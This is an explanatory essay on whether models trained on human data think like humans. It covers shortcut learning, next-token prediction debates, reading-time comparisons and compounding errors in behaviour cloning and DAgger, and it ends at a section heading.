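# Does learning from human data produce human-like cognition? Imitation, distribution shift and shortcuts

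## What would it mean for a trained model to think like a human?

Most of today's artificial intelligence learns from things that people have made or done. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from books, web pages and computer code. Image classifiers learn from photographs that people have labelled, and many robots learn from recordings of a person steering the machine. These systems often give the answer a person would give, but researchers disagree about whether they reach it in a human way, using human concepts. Part of the disagreement arises because the phrase "thinking like a human" covers several different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

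### How a network learns from people

Nearly all of these systems are neural networks. A network passes data through layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. A training procedure sets the weights automatically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that this procedure adjusts them whenever the network makes a mistake. After many adjustments, the network's outputs closely fit the training examples.

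What counts as a mistake depends on the kind of human data. For text, the right answer is the next token (a word or piece of a word) the writer wrote. For labelled pictures, it is the word a person attached to the picture, and for demonstrations, it is the action the person took. Learning to act from recorded demonstrations is called imitation learning. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the model learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation.

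For text, the usual score is the negative log-likelihood, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Worse predictions score higher: a probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Like the usual scores for labels and demonstrations, this score depends only on the model's output, not on how the network produced it.

Large language models (LLMs) are trained in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of mostly human-written text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever document it is given. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare the base model to an author who must work out the psychology of the characters in a story.

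Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. It can include fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific dataset, and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from human raters or from an automatic check that a calculation or a program is correct. An output that passes such a check may not resemble anything a person has written. Bengio and colleagues also describe a shift towards synthetic data, which comes from algorithms or simulations. "Learning from human data" therefore describes pretraining better than post-training.

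Developers usually test a model on examples set aside at random from the same collection as its training data, so a good score shows that the model does well on similar examples. The inputs in real use are rarely that similar to the training data. A difference between the situations in training and those in use is called a distribution shift, and an input unlike those in the training data is called out-of-distribution. A system that acts can also cause a distribution shift itself, because each small mistake changes the inputs it receives next.

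### Four kinds of likeness

A model resembles people in behaviour if it gives the outputs that people give in the situations tested. It resembles them in concepts if its representations, the patterns of activity by which it encodes inputs, group and separate things as people do, for example by grouping poodles with wolfhounds and not with wolves. It resembles them in mechanism if it goes through the same steps between input and output. It resembles them in generalisation if, in new situations, its answers change or stay the same where a person's would.

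Two systems can match in behaviour and generalisation but work differently inside. A pocket calculator and a careful clerk agree that 17 × 24 is 408, and they will agree on any other product that fits the display, but the clerk works in tens and units while the calculator uses binary circuits. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) uses the old comparison of an aeroplane and a bird, which both fly but by entirely different means.

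An expert who recognizes a chanterelle at a glance and a beginner who works through an identification key share a concept but use different mechanisms. Two navigators who apply the same method to two charts, one of which has a misprint in a far corner, share a mechanism, but their courses diverge once they sail into that corner.

A model can have a capacity without showing it in its behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on AI systems that act, borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. For example, a base model may be unable to reply in the format a test requires but still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

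Many different internal organisations can produce the same mapping from inputs to outputs, so human-level output from a machine does not show that it works the way a human does. The most tempting mistake is to explain the machine's output with the theory that explains the human's. Da Pelo and colleagues discuss this mistake as the "ascription fallacy".

The 2023 forum post *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* argues that a model's success at predicting human text does not show that it works the way the writers did. It compares a programmer with a Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs. A programmer can often work out in their head what a short program will print. The interpreter gets the same result by turning each statement into instructions for a processor. Each can predict the other's answer, though they have little in common internally.

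A commenter on that post objected that dozens of comparisons between language models and brain recordings suggest that models and brains handle meaning similarly. The post's author replied that those comparisons concern the parts of the brain that process language, while the post was about human cognition as a whole. The two seem to have been arguing partly about different kinds of similarity, the commenter about concepts and the author about mechanism, so both could be right.

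*Agentic Large Language Models* contrasts anthropomorphism, which means reading human tendencies into a model's output too easily, with the opposite error of "anthropocentric bias". This bias means dismissing a capacity because the system does not achieve it in a recognisably human way, such as denying that a calculator can multiply because its method is not human.

### Why the examples do not settle the matter

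Training on human examples, however many, does not force a learner to generalize as humans do, because many different rules fit any finite set of examples and can give different answers on new cases.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a case small enough to work through. An unknown rule takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number from 0 to 18. There are three observations: 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8, and 11 gives 11. What does 0 give? Most people would guess 0, on the rule *f*(*x*) = *x*. Now take the rule

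*f*(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11),

keeping only the remainder after division by 19. The added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so this rule fits the observations just as well, and it sends 0 to 9.

Sixteen inputs remain unobserved, and each could go to any of 19 outputs, so 19¹⁶ rules fit the examples, about 288 quintillion. For each number from 0 to 18, an equal share of these rules, about 15 quintillion, sends 0 to that number. A learner with no preference among rules would therefore have learned nothing about 0. Results of this type are called No Free Lunch theorems. Experience with earlier problems doesn't solve this, because "what worked before will work again" is itself a generalisation from examples.

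When several rules fit the data, the one a learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some rules over others. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. Bias in this sense is not a defect, because a learner without it could not predict anything.

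*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) distinguishes two forms of inductive bias. A restriction bias rules out some rules entirely. For example, a learner that sorts good mangoes from bad ones by colour and softness might only be able to draw a straight line between them. A preference bias favours some rules over others that fit the data equally well, but leaves those others available.

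*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) lists four sources of the bias in a neural network: the architecture, the training data, the score that training improves and the procedure that adjusts the weights. One well-known effect is a tendency to learn simple functions, which *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes as an intuitive explanation of why networks generalise on real-world data.

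That explanation has two weaknesses. Classical theorems link good generalisation to the simplicity of the whole class of rules the learner can choose from, but Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem links it to the simplicity of the single rule the learner ends up with. Ebtekar and colleagues also point out that how simple a rule is depends on the language used to describe it.

The dependence on language seems the more important of the two for human-likeness. A rule that is short when expressed in terms of a network's layers may be complicated for a person, and vice versa. How a person interprets a photograph depends on evolution and years of handling objects, while a network's output depends on its architecture and update procedure. They can learn different rules from the same examples without either making a logical mistake.

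### The cow and the grass

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the danger with photographs of cows. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the training data contain 10,000 photographs of cows, of which 9,900 show grass, and 10,000 photographs of other things, none of which show grass. A network could learn the rule "grass means cow", which gets only the 100 cow pictures without grass wrong. The slightly longer rule "grass, or one of these 100 pictures, means cow" gets every training picture right.

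If both rules are tested on 1,000 new cow photographs from the same source, 990 with grass and 10 without, each finds 990 cows and misses 10, an error of 1%. A rule that goes by the animal's shape, but misses 2% of cows because of fog or an awkward angle, would find 980 and score below the grass rules.

Of 1,000 cows on a beach, the shape rule still finds about 980 and the grass rules find none. The rule "grass means cow" misses exactly the cows that stand somewhere without grass, which are 1% of cows in the ordinary test, 30% on a farm with that share of its cows in the yard, and 100% on the beach. Grass can also mislead, because the rule counts an empty meadow as a cow. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) notes that any feature that was predictive in training can mislead.

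Better data would expose this rule. If half of the 10,000 other photographs showed meadows without cows, the grass rule would get 5,000 of them wrong, and training would push the network away from it. The rule "grass and something with four legs" would still work until someone added photographs of sheep. Each addition rules out the shortcuts that somebody thought of, and Geirhos and colleagues hold that even very large real-world datasets usually leave many others available. More generally, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Such models may behave very differently in use.

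The grass rule is a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data and on similar tests but fails where the intended rule would still work. Here the designers intended the model to recognise cows, but the data may not express that intention. Nothing in those 20,000 photographs shows that the target is "cow" rather than "cow pasture". A surveyor using the same pictures to map pasture would want the model to rely on grass, and the animal's shape would be a poor substitute.

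A method can differ from a human's without being a shortcut. A calculator does sums differently from a clerk, but its method still works on new sums. People also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pupil who learns a history book by rote, does well in a multiple-choice exam and would struggle with an essay. Experiments are needed to determine how often image models rely on shortcuts.

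### What hangs on the answer

The question matters partly because it bears on whether people can trust a model in new situations. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, imagine a doctor who consults a model about a perplexing case and gets an intriguing diagnosis. The model scores 95% on a medical diagnosis benchmark, but it could have relied extensively on shortcuts to do so, so she can't tell from the score whether to believe this diagnosis. She could look up how the model did on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the disease she is trying to identify.

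Queloz and Beckmann conclude that the doctor needs to know something about the process that produced the output, because only what stays the same across cases can support trust in a new one. Their argument requires that the process be sound, but it need not be human-like. A human-like process would still help her, since doctors have long experience of how other doctors make mistakes.

Thinking like a human would also make a model easier to predict. People judge a model from a few answers, as they judge one another. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) constructs two models to show what can result. The first answers every arithmetic question correctly but no other questions. The second does arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn before multivariable. The second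 model does at least as well as the first on every question.

A user who sees the stronger model solve harder calculus problems will reasonably trust it with easier ones. If the user then gives it equal numbers of arithmetic, easier calculus and harder calculus questions, it gets a third of them wrong. The weaker model, which the user trusts only with arithmetic, gets none wrong. The stronger model does more harm because, unlike a person, it can do the harder calculus but not the easier kind.

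Marks and colleagues describe three common pictures of an AI assistant: a rigid program that matches patterns, an alien with inscrutable thoughts, and something like a digital human. They observe that the right way to make an assistant useful and safe differs a good deal from one picture to the next.

Instructing a trained model in ordinary words works best if the words pick out the same things for the model as for the person using them. Suppose a farmer instructs a drone to keep away from the cows, but the drone classifies things as "cow" by detecting grass. It will avoid the meadows and fly low over the herd in the yard. In trials over open pasture, it would have appeared to follow the instruction, because the cows there were standing on grass. A mismatch like this would be much harder to notice with words such as "harm" or "consent", which don't name objects with a visible shape.

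## Does predicting human text require thinking as humans do?

The training objective alone supports neither the claim that a language model must think like humans nor the claim that it must be alien. Some people make the first claim because pretraining text is mostly the product of human thought, and they conclude that predicting it well requires similar thinking. Others make the second because predicting what all kinds of people write is so different from being one person.

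### What the best possible predictor does

The average of the score −ln *p* over a body of text is the cross-entropy. Suppose that in some context the text continues with token *x* with true probability *P*(*x*), and the model gives that token *Q*(*x*). The expected score then splits into two parts:

−Σ *P*(*x*) ln *Q*(*x*) = −Σ *P*(*x*) ln *P*(*x*) + Σ *P*(*x*) ln [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)].

The first part is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the continuation is even to someone who knows the true probabilities. Training cannot reduce it. The second part is the divergence of the model from the text, which is never negative and is zero only if *Q* equals *P*. A model therefore achieves the lowest possible score by matching the text's probabilities in every context that occurs there. Its probabilities in contexts that never occur do not affect the score.

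Suppose two authors each wrote half of a pile of letters. Author A spells "colour" that way with probability 0.9 and as "color" otherwise, while author B uses "colour" with probability 0.1. If a letter opens with "colour", the probability that A wrote it is 0.9, because A's letters open that way nine times as often as B's. The best prediction of the next word then gives A's habits a weight of 0.9 and B's a weight of 0.1. If the same word comes up again, "colour" should get a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

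Neither author writes "colour" with probability 0.82. A model that imitated A would give it probability 0.9 and do slightly worse, with an expected log loss of 0.501 instead of 0.471. The 0.471 is entropy, and the remaining 0.030 comes from assuming the writer is A when that is uncertain.

When the model generates text, however, a program draws a word from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. One "colour" makes the odds 9 to 1 that A is the author, two make them 81 to 1 and three make them 729 to 1, while each "color" divides them by nine. After ten such spellings, about 98.7% of generated letters have odds of at least 6,561 to 1 for one author or the other. So a model whose predictions match neither author soon writes letters that read like the work of one of them.

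Real text has far more than two possible authors. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation selections from the work* points out that a language model generally lacks the information to simulate the process that actually produced its input.

The minimum also leaves open how the model gets its probabilities. Let *d* be the number of times "colour" has appeared so far minus the number of times "color" has. The best probability for "colour" is then

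(0.9 × 9<sup>*d*</sup> + 0.1) / (9<sup>*d*</sup> + 1).

A machine that keeps this tally gets the best possible score on the spelling, though all it stores about the authors is two numbers. Another machine could store a detailed account of both people, including where they went to school, and get the same score. Tallies like this predict richer text poorly, because predicting it well requires knowing a lot about writers and the world. But even a predictor with that knowledge need not use it as a writer would.

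### Is predicting people harder than being one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warnings about advanced AI, thinks learning from human text is unlikely to produce human-like cognition. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) describes a list, probably somewhere on the internet, in which each line gives the product of two primes followed by the primes. Whoever wrote "8633, 89, 97" could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them. The model is given 8633 first and has to find 89. With large enough primes, predicting the factors becomes hopeless, even though multiplying them is still easy for the writer.

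In the formula above, the entropy term is almost zero here because the product determines the factors. Nearly all of the model's penalty is divergence, which a better predictor could in principle remove. A system that only had to write plausible lines could choose its own primes and avoid having to factor the product.

Other examples in the post are less artificial. The results section of a scientific paper depends on how an experiment came out, and a news story depends on what happened that day. Some writers spend days on a passage that the model must predict with a fixed number of layers for each token. Predicting which mistake a particular person will make can also take a lot of skill, even though making the mistake takes none. Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", and that it would be surprising if models trained on it ended up thinking as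 humans do.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit replied that the comparison doesn't work, because part of what brains do is predict sensory signals. Without limits on resources, that task is as open-ended as predicting text. Kulveit's example is a friend who worked on the data behind the discovery of the Higgs particle, and whose brain had to model the output of billions of collisions passing through a complicated detector. Kulveit thinks the real differences are the data each system predicts, its architecture and its limits. These differences can push a model towards human methods or away from them.

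A system with finite resources will not use them on every prediction that would improve its score. Kulveit separates systematic errors from random ones. Suppose a pupil who forgets to carry writes 47 + 38 = 75. The easiest way to predict the pupil's next wrong answer is probably to add without carrying, as the pupil does, so prediction here favours copying the human process. Predicting a random slip of the pen would require an absurd amount of knowledge, so a limited model would do better to ignore it.

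A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made a similar point with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see an encrypted version of your opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a player who ignores the message and chooses at random still wins a third of the time. We can infer little about what an ordinary player is doing from the difficulty of perfect play, and the same is true of predictors that are far from perfect.

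In the discussion, Yudkowsky said he had aimed the post at people who believed that a model trained to imitate human text cannot become smarter than the text. He agreed that predicting text perfectly is not harder in principle than perfectly doing the tasks humans evolved for, and said he had not meant to claim it was. He later endorsed a more modest reading of the post, that text prediction, like chess or calculating digits of pi, leaves room for improvement beyond the human level.

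On that reading the argument seems sound to me, and Kulveit accepted it too. It shows that the objective does not cap ability at the human level, but whether the method is human is a separate question. A mind that used ordinary human methods, but ran a thousand times faster and forgot nothing, could outdo every author in its training data. The spelling tally doesn't work like a person at all, yet it can do very little.

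Another comment on the post suggested investigating how a model makes predictions by asking it how a news story will turn out, and then asking it to predict the step-by-step reasoning of a person working out the same thing. If predicting the person's reasoning gives better answers, part of the model's ability comes from reproducing human steps. If asking directly works better, the model has some other way of reaching the answer. The result could differ between questions, even for the same model.

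### Simulators and actresses

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, offers another picture, in which a base model continues a document. Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, contrasts this with three older ideas of what an advanced AI might be: an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that carries out orders and an oracle that answers questions. If a user tells a base model to write a poem about trees, it may continue the document in some other way. In one story that janus relates, the model was continuing a text that happened to contain a question, and it gave a poor answer. When the user asked how a super-smart AI would answer the question, the model gave a good one.

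In janus's terms, the model is a simulator, like the laws of physics, and the characters in its text are like events governed by those laws. On this view, a chatbot's helpful assistant is one more character, an idea the persona selection model later developed.

The simulator analogy fits generation well, because letters drawn from the two-author model have the same statistics as letters from a process that tosses a coin to choose an author and then lets that author write. It fits the inside of the model less well. A weather simulation holds a state, such as the pressure and temperature at each point, and updates it step by step, whereas the spelling tally produces the same letters without any state that contains an author.

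The simulator picture doesn't imply an alien mind either. In a comment on *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, janus agreed that human intelligence also looks largely like the product of learning by prediction. In the 2023 paper *Bridging Predictive Minds*, Kulveit compared language models with active inference, a theory that brains predict their sensations and act to make those sensations match the predictions. He found that the models fit the theory except that they lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects.

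Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compare the model to an excellent actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar. She may become very good at acting drunk, but she doesn't get drunk. If she did, she would start confusing one drunk with another and her predictions would get worse, so anyone adjusting her brain to improve them would adjust it away from drunkenness.

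People often predict someone else's anger by feeling a little of it themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares say this works because human brains share a structure, so one can serve as a template for another. A language model starts without such a template. They also argue that good reasoning about an uncertain event usually keeps many possibilities open, as the mixture of two authors does, instead of playing out one of them in detail.

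I think the example makes the case look stronger than it is. Drunkenness impairs thinking in general, so it would make a predictor worse, but much of what people do when they write would help a predictor. For example, the obvious way to predict the total at the bottom of an accountant's column is to add up the column. The actress also already had a mind when she walked into the bar, whereas a network starts with random weights and gets whatever it has from training. The analogy supports the claim that a model as a whole need not be in the state of the character it is predicting, but it gives much less reason to think that no part of the model works as a person does. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves allow that simulation is sometimes the best practical method.

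Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that a system's training objective doesn't tell us how it thinks. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but someone doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Researchers at Anthropic examined the internals of the company's model Claude to learn how it predicts where a line of text will break. They found that it represents the number of characters so far as a position on a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by rotating such curves. Nobody could have deduced this mechanism from the cross-entropy formula. People don't notice anything like it in their own heads either, but the post cites research that found similarly strange geometry in the brain cells that track location. Introspection is therefore a poor guide to what a human-like mechanism would look like.

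### Contests between people and models

Language models can exceed human ability at predicting text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token of a web page, see the correct one, and then guess the token after it. People were right in 29% of their 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3, a leading model of 2020, was right 56% of the time. GPT-Neo-125M, a model about a thousand times smaller, still beat every person. Practice seemed to help little, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses all scored between 26% and 32%.

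People find it awkward to guess tokens that are only fragments of words, and the gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words. Models are also trained on whole probability distributions rather than single guesses, so in a second game the researchers asked 54 people how likely one token was compared with another. They used the answers to estimate human perplexity, which is cross-entropy converted into an effective number of equally likely choices. People did worse than GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million weights. The estimate is rough because players could choose from only 11 levels of confidence and many people are bad at putting numbers on their confidence.

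Yet the same people could write much more coherent text than GPT-2. Prediction requires spreading probability over all the plausible continuations, including details that no reader would care about, while a writer needs only one reasonable continuation. The models were small by today's standards but already predicted the next token better than people, and *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that this may be partly because they stored more general knowledge than a person can.

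### What reading times reveal

Deliberate guessing may also be a poor measure of human prediction, which mostly happens without effort. Readers slow down at words they did not expect. According to surprisal theory, the extra time grows with −ln *p*, where *p* is the word's probability in context. Pretraining reduces this same quantity, so researchers can test how well a model's score for each word accounts for the time people spent reading it.

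Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested how well surprisal from 17 models predicts human reading times. The models came from three families and ranged from about 124 million to 66 billion weights. One dataset came from 181 people who read ten stories, pressing a key for each word. The other came from tracking the eyes of ten people as they read 67 newspaper editorials. Oh and Schuler first predicted the times from simple features such as word length and position, then added one model's surprisal and measured how much the fit improved.

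In each model family, on both datasets, surprisal from the smallest model improved the fit to reading times most, and the larger models did steadily worse, even though they predicted the text itself better. Their errors in predicting reading times were mainly on names, other nouns and adjectives, which people read more slowly than the models' low surprisal implied. On such words, the largest models typically gave the correct word more than four times the probability that the smallest did. For example, a reader still takes time over "Presley" after "Elvis", even though a large model gives it a probability close to 1.

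Earlier work with weaker models had found the opposite, that better predictors matched readers better. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, reconciled the two results by varying the amount of training. For most models of contemporary size, the fit to reading times improved until about two billion tokens and then declined. Researchers disagree about why the models' behaviour became less like that of readers after that point.

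Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the differences between language models' predictions and people's to memory. An English-speaking child encounters at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Models can often finish "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", which many readers never knew or have forgotten. They can also still access the exact words from many pages back. People stumble over "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, but models predict only mild difficulty, perhaps because they can keep both readings available. In several experiments, limiting a model's access to earlier words made its predictions more like those of readers.

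But *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) complicates that account. Models trained with a memory that fades, as a person's does, learned language better but predicted reading times worse, even with only 10 million words of training data. The decline in prediction accuracy also didn't follow the pattern expected from memorising rare words. Evidently, making one component more human-like doesn't necessarily make the whole model's expectations more human-like.

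Reading times may be a narrow measure of human prediction. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, note that the eyes usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word. The N400, a brain response associated with activating a word's meaning, appears only after 300 to 500 milliseconds. Eye movements may therefore have to depend on something shallower than meaning, such as how often one word follows another. Across three families of models and two sets of eye-tracking data, the models whose predictions most resembled simple counts of two- and three-word sequences also matched reading times best. However, other research they cite found that better language models match the N400 better. A large model could thus predict later stages of comprehension well even if it predicts eye movements poorly.

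Comparing a network's layers is another way to separate early processing from late. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, took next-word predictions from the intermediate layers of 21 models, as if each network had stopped early. The inner layers of large models matched human data at least as well as small models did. With the simpler of two methods, early layers improved the fit to key-press times on the ten stories about three times as much as the last layers did. The last layers did best when people had to choose the right continuation from two options, a slower task. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) found a related pattern in five languages. Early-layer representations better predicted initial reading time on a word, while surprisal better predicted total reading time.

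These results weaken the claim that larger models are simply less human-like, but large models have many layers to choose from, and the best of many will tend to look good. In *The Depth of a Prediction*, Riccio and Maturo (2026) point out that Kuribayashi and colleagues chose the best layer for each dataset and measured its fit on the same data. In their own study, Riccio and Maturo tested predictions on data held back from the fitting. For each of 81,957 words, they measured how deep in the network the prediction took shape. Among equally surprising words, people read more slowly those whose predictions took shape late in the network. Untrained networks did not show this effect.

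This comes closer to evidence about mechanism, because it concerns the order of a network's computations. The effect is small, about a third of what a model's overall uncertainty about the next word adds. It also varies so much between datasets that the average gain across them was not clearly above zero. Riccio and Maturo also mention earlier research showing that image classifiers need more layers to settle on an answer for harder pictures. Many systems that work in stages may take longer over hard cases, whether or not their stages are alike.

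## Why can small copying errors grow into large failures?

In the reading-time studies, the model predicted each next word of a text that a person had written, so a bad prediction did not affect the next one. But a system that drives a car or writes its own text has to continue from the result of its last action. A small mistake can put it in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make another. A learner can therefore match people closely in the situations they encounter and still fail in situations that its own mistakes lead to.

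### Learning to steer from a driver

Suppose a demonstrator performs a task *n* times, taking *T* steps each time. At step *t* of run *i*, the demonstrator is in situation *s*<sub>*it*</sub> and takes action *a*<sub>*it*</sub>. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. Behaviour cloning chooses, from all the policies the learner can represent, the one with the lowest total

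Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*t*</sub> −ln π(*a*<sub>*it*</sub> | *s*<sub>*it*</sub>).

This is the same negative log-likelihood, with actions in place of tokens. The sum covers only situations the demonstrator reached, but when the policy is used, its own actions affect which situations it encounters.

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, trace cloning to ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. The first version, which Pomerleau (1988) described in *ALVINN*, learned from 1,200 simulated pictures of roads rather than from a human driver. Each picture was paired with the curve that would bring the van back to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. The network then drove the van along a 400-metre path through the woods at half a metre per second. Pomerleau already planned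 to train it on a human's driving, and he foresaw that it would need examples of returning to the middle of the road after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving.

Two years later the network did learn from a person, who drove for about five minutes at 4 miles per hour. A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings contained almost no examples of steering back to it. Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, solved this by shifting and rotating each camera image in software to make 14 more, in which the van seemed to be up to 1.25 metres out of place or up to 6 degrees off course. A simple steering model calculated how to steer from each new position to the point the driver had been heading for, so only one in fifteen training examples showed what the driver had actually done. After this training, the van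 drove itself at up to 20 miles per hour.

### From a 1% error rate to a third of the task

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how badly plain cloning can go wrong. Let ε be the chance, averaged over the *T* steps, that the learner would choose a different action from the demonstrator in the situations the demonstrator encounters. Each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1.

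Until its first mistake, the learner faces the same situations the demonstrator would. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the run is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is *T*ε. The demonstrations give no information about what happens after that, so in the worst case the learner incurs a loss of 1 at all *T* steps. The expected extra loss is then at most *T*ε × *T* = *T*²ε.

With ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100 this bound is 100, the whole task. The actual loss depends on what follows a slip. If the learner gets back on track immediately each time, it loses 100 × 0.01 = 1 step on average. If it can never undo the first slip, the chance that it is still on track at step *t* is 0.99<sup>*t*</sup>, and the expected number of lost steps is

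Σ (1 − 0.99<sup>*t*</sup>) for *t* = 1 to 100, or about 37.

Smaller error rates show the quadratic growth more clearly, because the loss is then still far from its ceiling:

| Error rate ε | Steps *T* | Steps lost if every slip is undone at once | Steps lost if the first slip is permanent | Bound *T*²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |

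Doubling the length of the task in the last two rows doubles the loss if the learner recovers, but nearly quadruples it otherwise.

Most real tasks lie between these extremes. Whether an error is permanent depends on both the environment and what the learner has learned. A car that drifts towards the verge can usually be steered back, but a cloned policy may not have learned how, because its demonstrator never drifted.

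### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Pomerleau could compute the missing recoveries because the geometry of a road is simple. For other tasks, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed getting them from the demonstrator. Their method is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on those runs by ordinary cloning.
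2. The learner performs the task while a program records every situation it gets into. In early rounds the expert may take some of the steps, so that a bad learner doesn't spend the whole run in places a better one would never reach.
3. The expert marks each recorded situation with the action they would have taken there.
4. The learner trains again on all the data so far, old and new, and the cycle returns to the second step.

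After the last round, the researchers keep whichever policy did best in testing.

In this guarantee, ε is now the learner's average error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Suppose the expert takes every step in a run of *T* steps, and the steps are then handed to the learner one at a time, starting with the first, while the expert still takes the rest. Each handover adds to the penalty only if the learner's action differs from the expert's, which has an average chance of ε, and then it adds at most *u*. After *T* handovers the learner takes every step, and the extra penalty is at most *uT*ε on average.

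If the expert can always recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the bound grows in proportion to *T*. With *u* = 3, the learner in the example loses at most 3 steps in 100. But if one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is *T*²ε again.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and a simple linear controller learned it from images of 25 by 19 pixels. With cloning, more laps of data did not reduce the number of falls because the laps were all alike. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The cloned player often got stuck against one because its data contained no examples of getting away. With DAgger, the player eventually learned to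 get away.

The Mario expert was a planning program, so it could easily label thousands of situations. A human expert has to label new situations in every round, judging how they would steer a vehicle that the learner is driving badly. On a real road, this also means letting the learner drive before it can do so safely.

### When plain cloning is enough

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that cloning has a much better guarantee than the *T*² bound suggests, provided certain conditions hold. To see why, suppose the demonstrator follows a fixed rule, and the learner chooses among a million candidate rules, one of which is the right one. A wrong candidate that departs from the demonstrator at some point in 2% of runs has a 0.98<sup>1000</sup> chance of matching all of 1,000 demonstrations, or about 1.7 in a billion. Even with a million such candidates,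 the chance that any of them matches them all is below 0.2%. The learner will therefore almost certainly choose a rule that matches the demonstrator from start to finish in at least 98% of runs, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000, and so lose at most 2% of the total reward.

The older analysis combined two worst cases that cannot occur together. An error rate of 2% per step could mean that 2% of runs are wrong throughout, or that nearly every run contains a mistake or two. Scattered mistakes are the ones that multiply over a long run, but a rule that makes them contradicts nearly every demonstration, so training eliminates it quickly.

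The argument requires that the learner can represent the demonstrator's rule exactly and that it uses the same weights at every step, as language models do. If each step has a separate rule, there are far more candidate rules, and the guarantee again includes a factor of *T*. Foster and colleagues score the learner by the negative log-likelihood, so they can also cover demonstrators who act partly at random. The guarantee is weaker for these demonstrators. If reward comes at every step, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the total loss below a fixed amount can grow with the square of the length.

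They also proved that, under these conditions, no method, even one that consults the expert during training as DAgger does, can improve on cloning for every set of policies. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss as a share of total reward did not grow as the task got longer. Results for text generation were mostly similar, though less clear.

The kart results are consistent with this. A linear function of 475 pixels is unlikely to capture exactly how a person steers, so the kart learner probably failed the first condition. It is doubtful that human demonstrators in general meet that condition, because they act on things that no camera records.

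### Actions that can be slightly wrong

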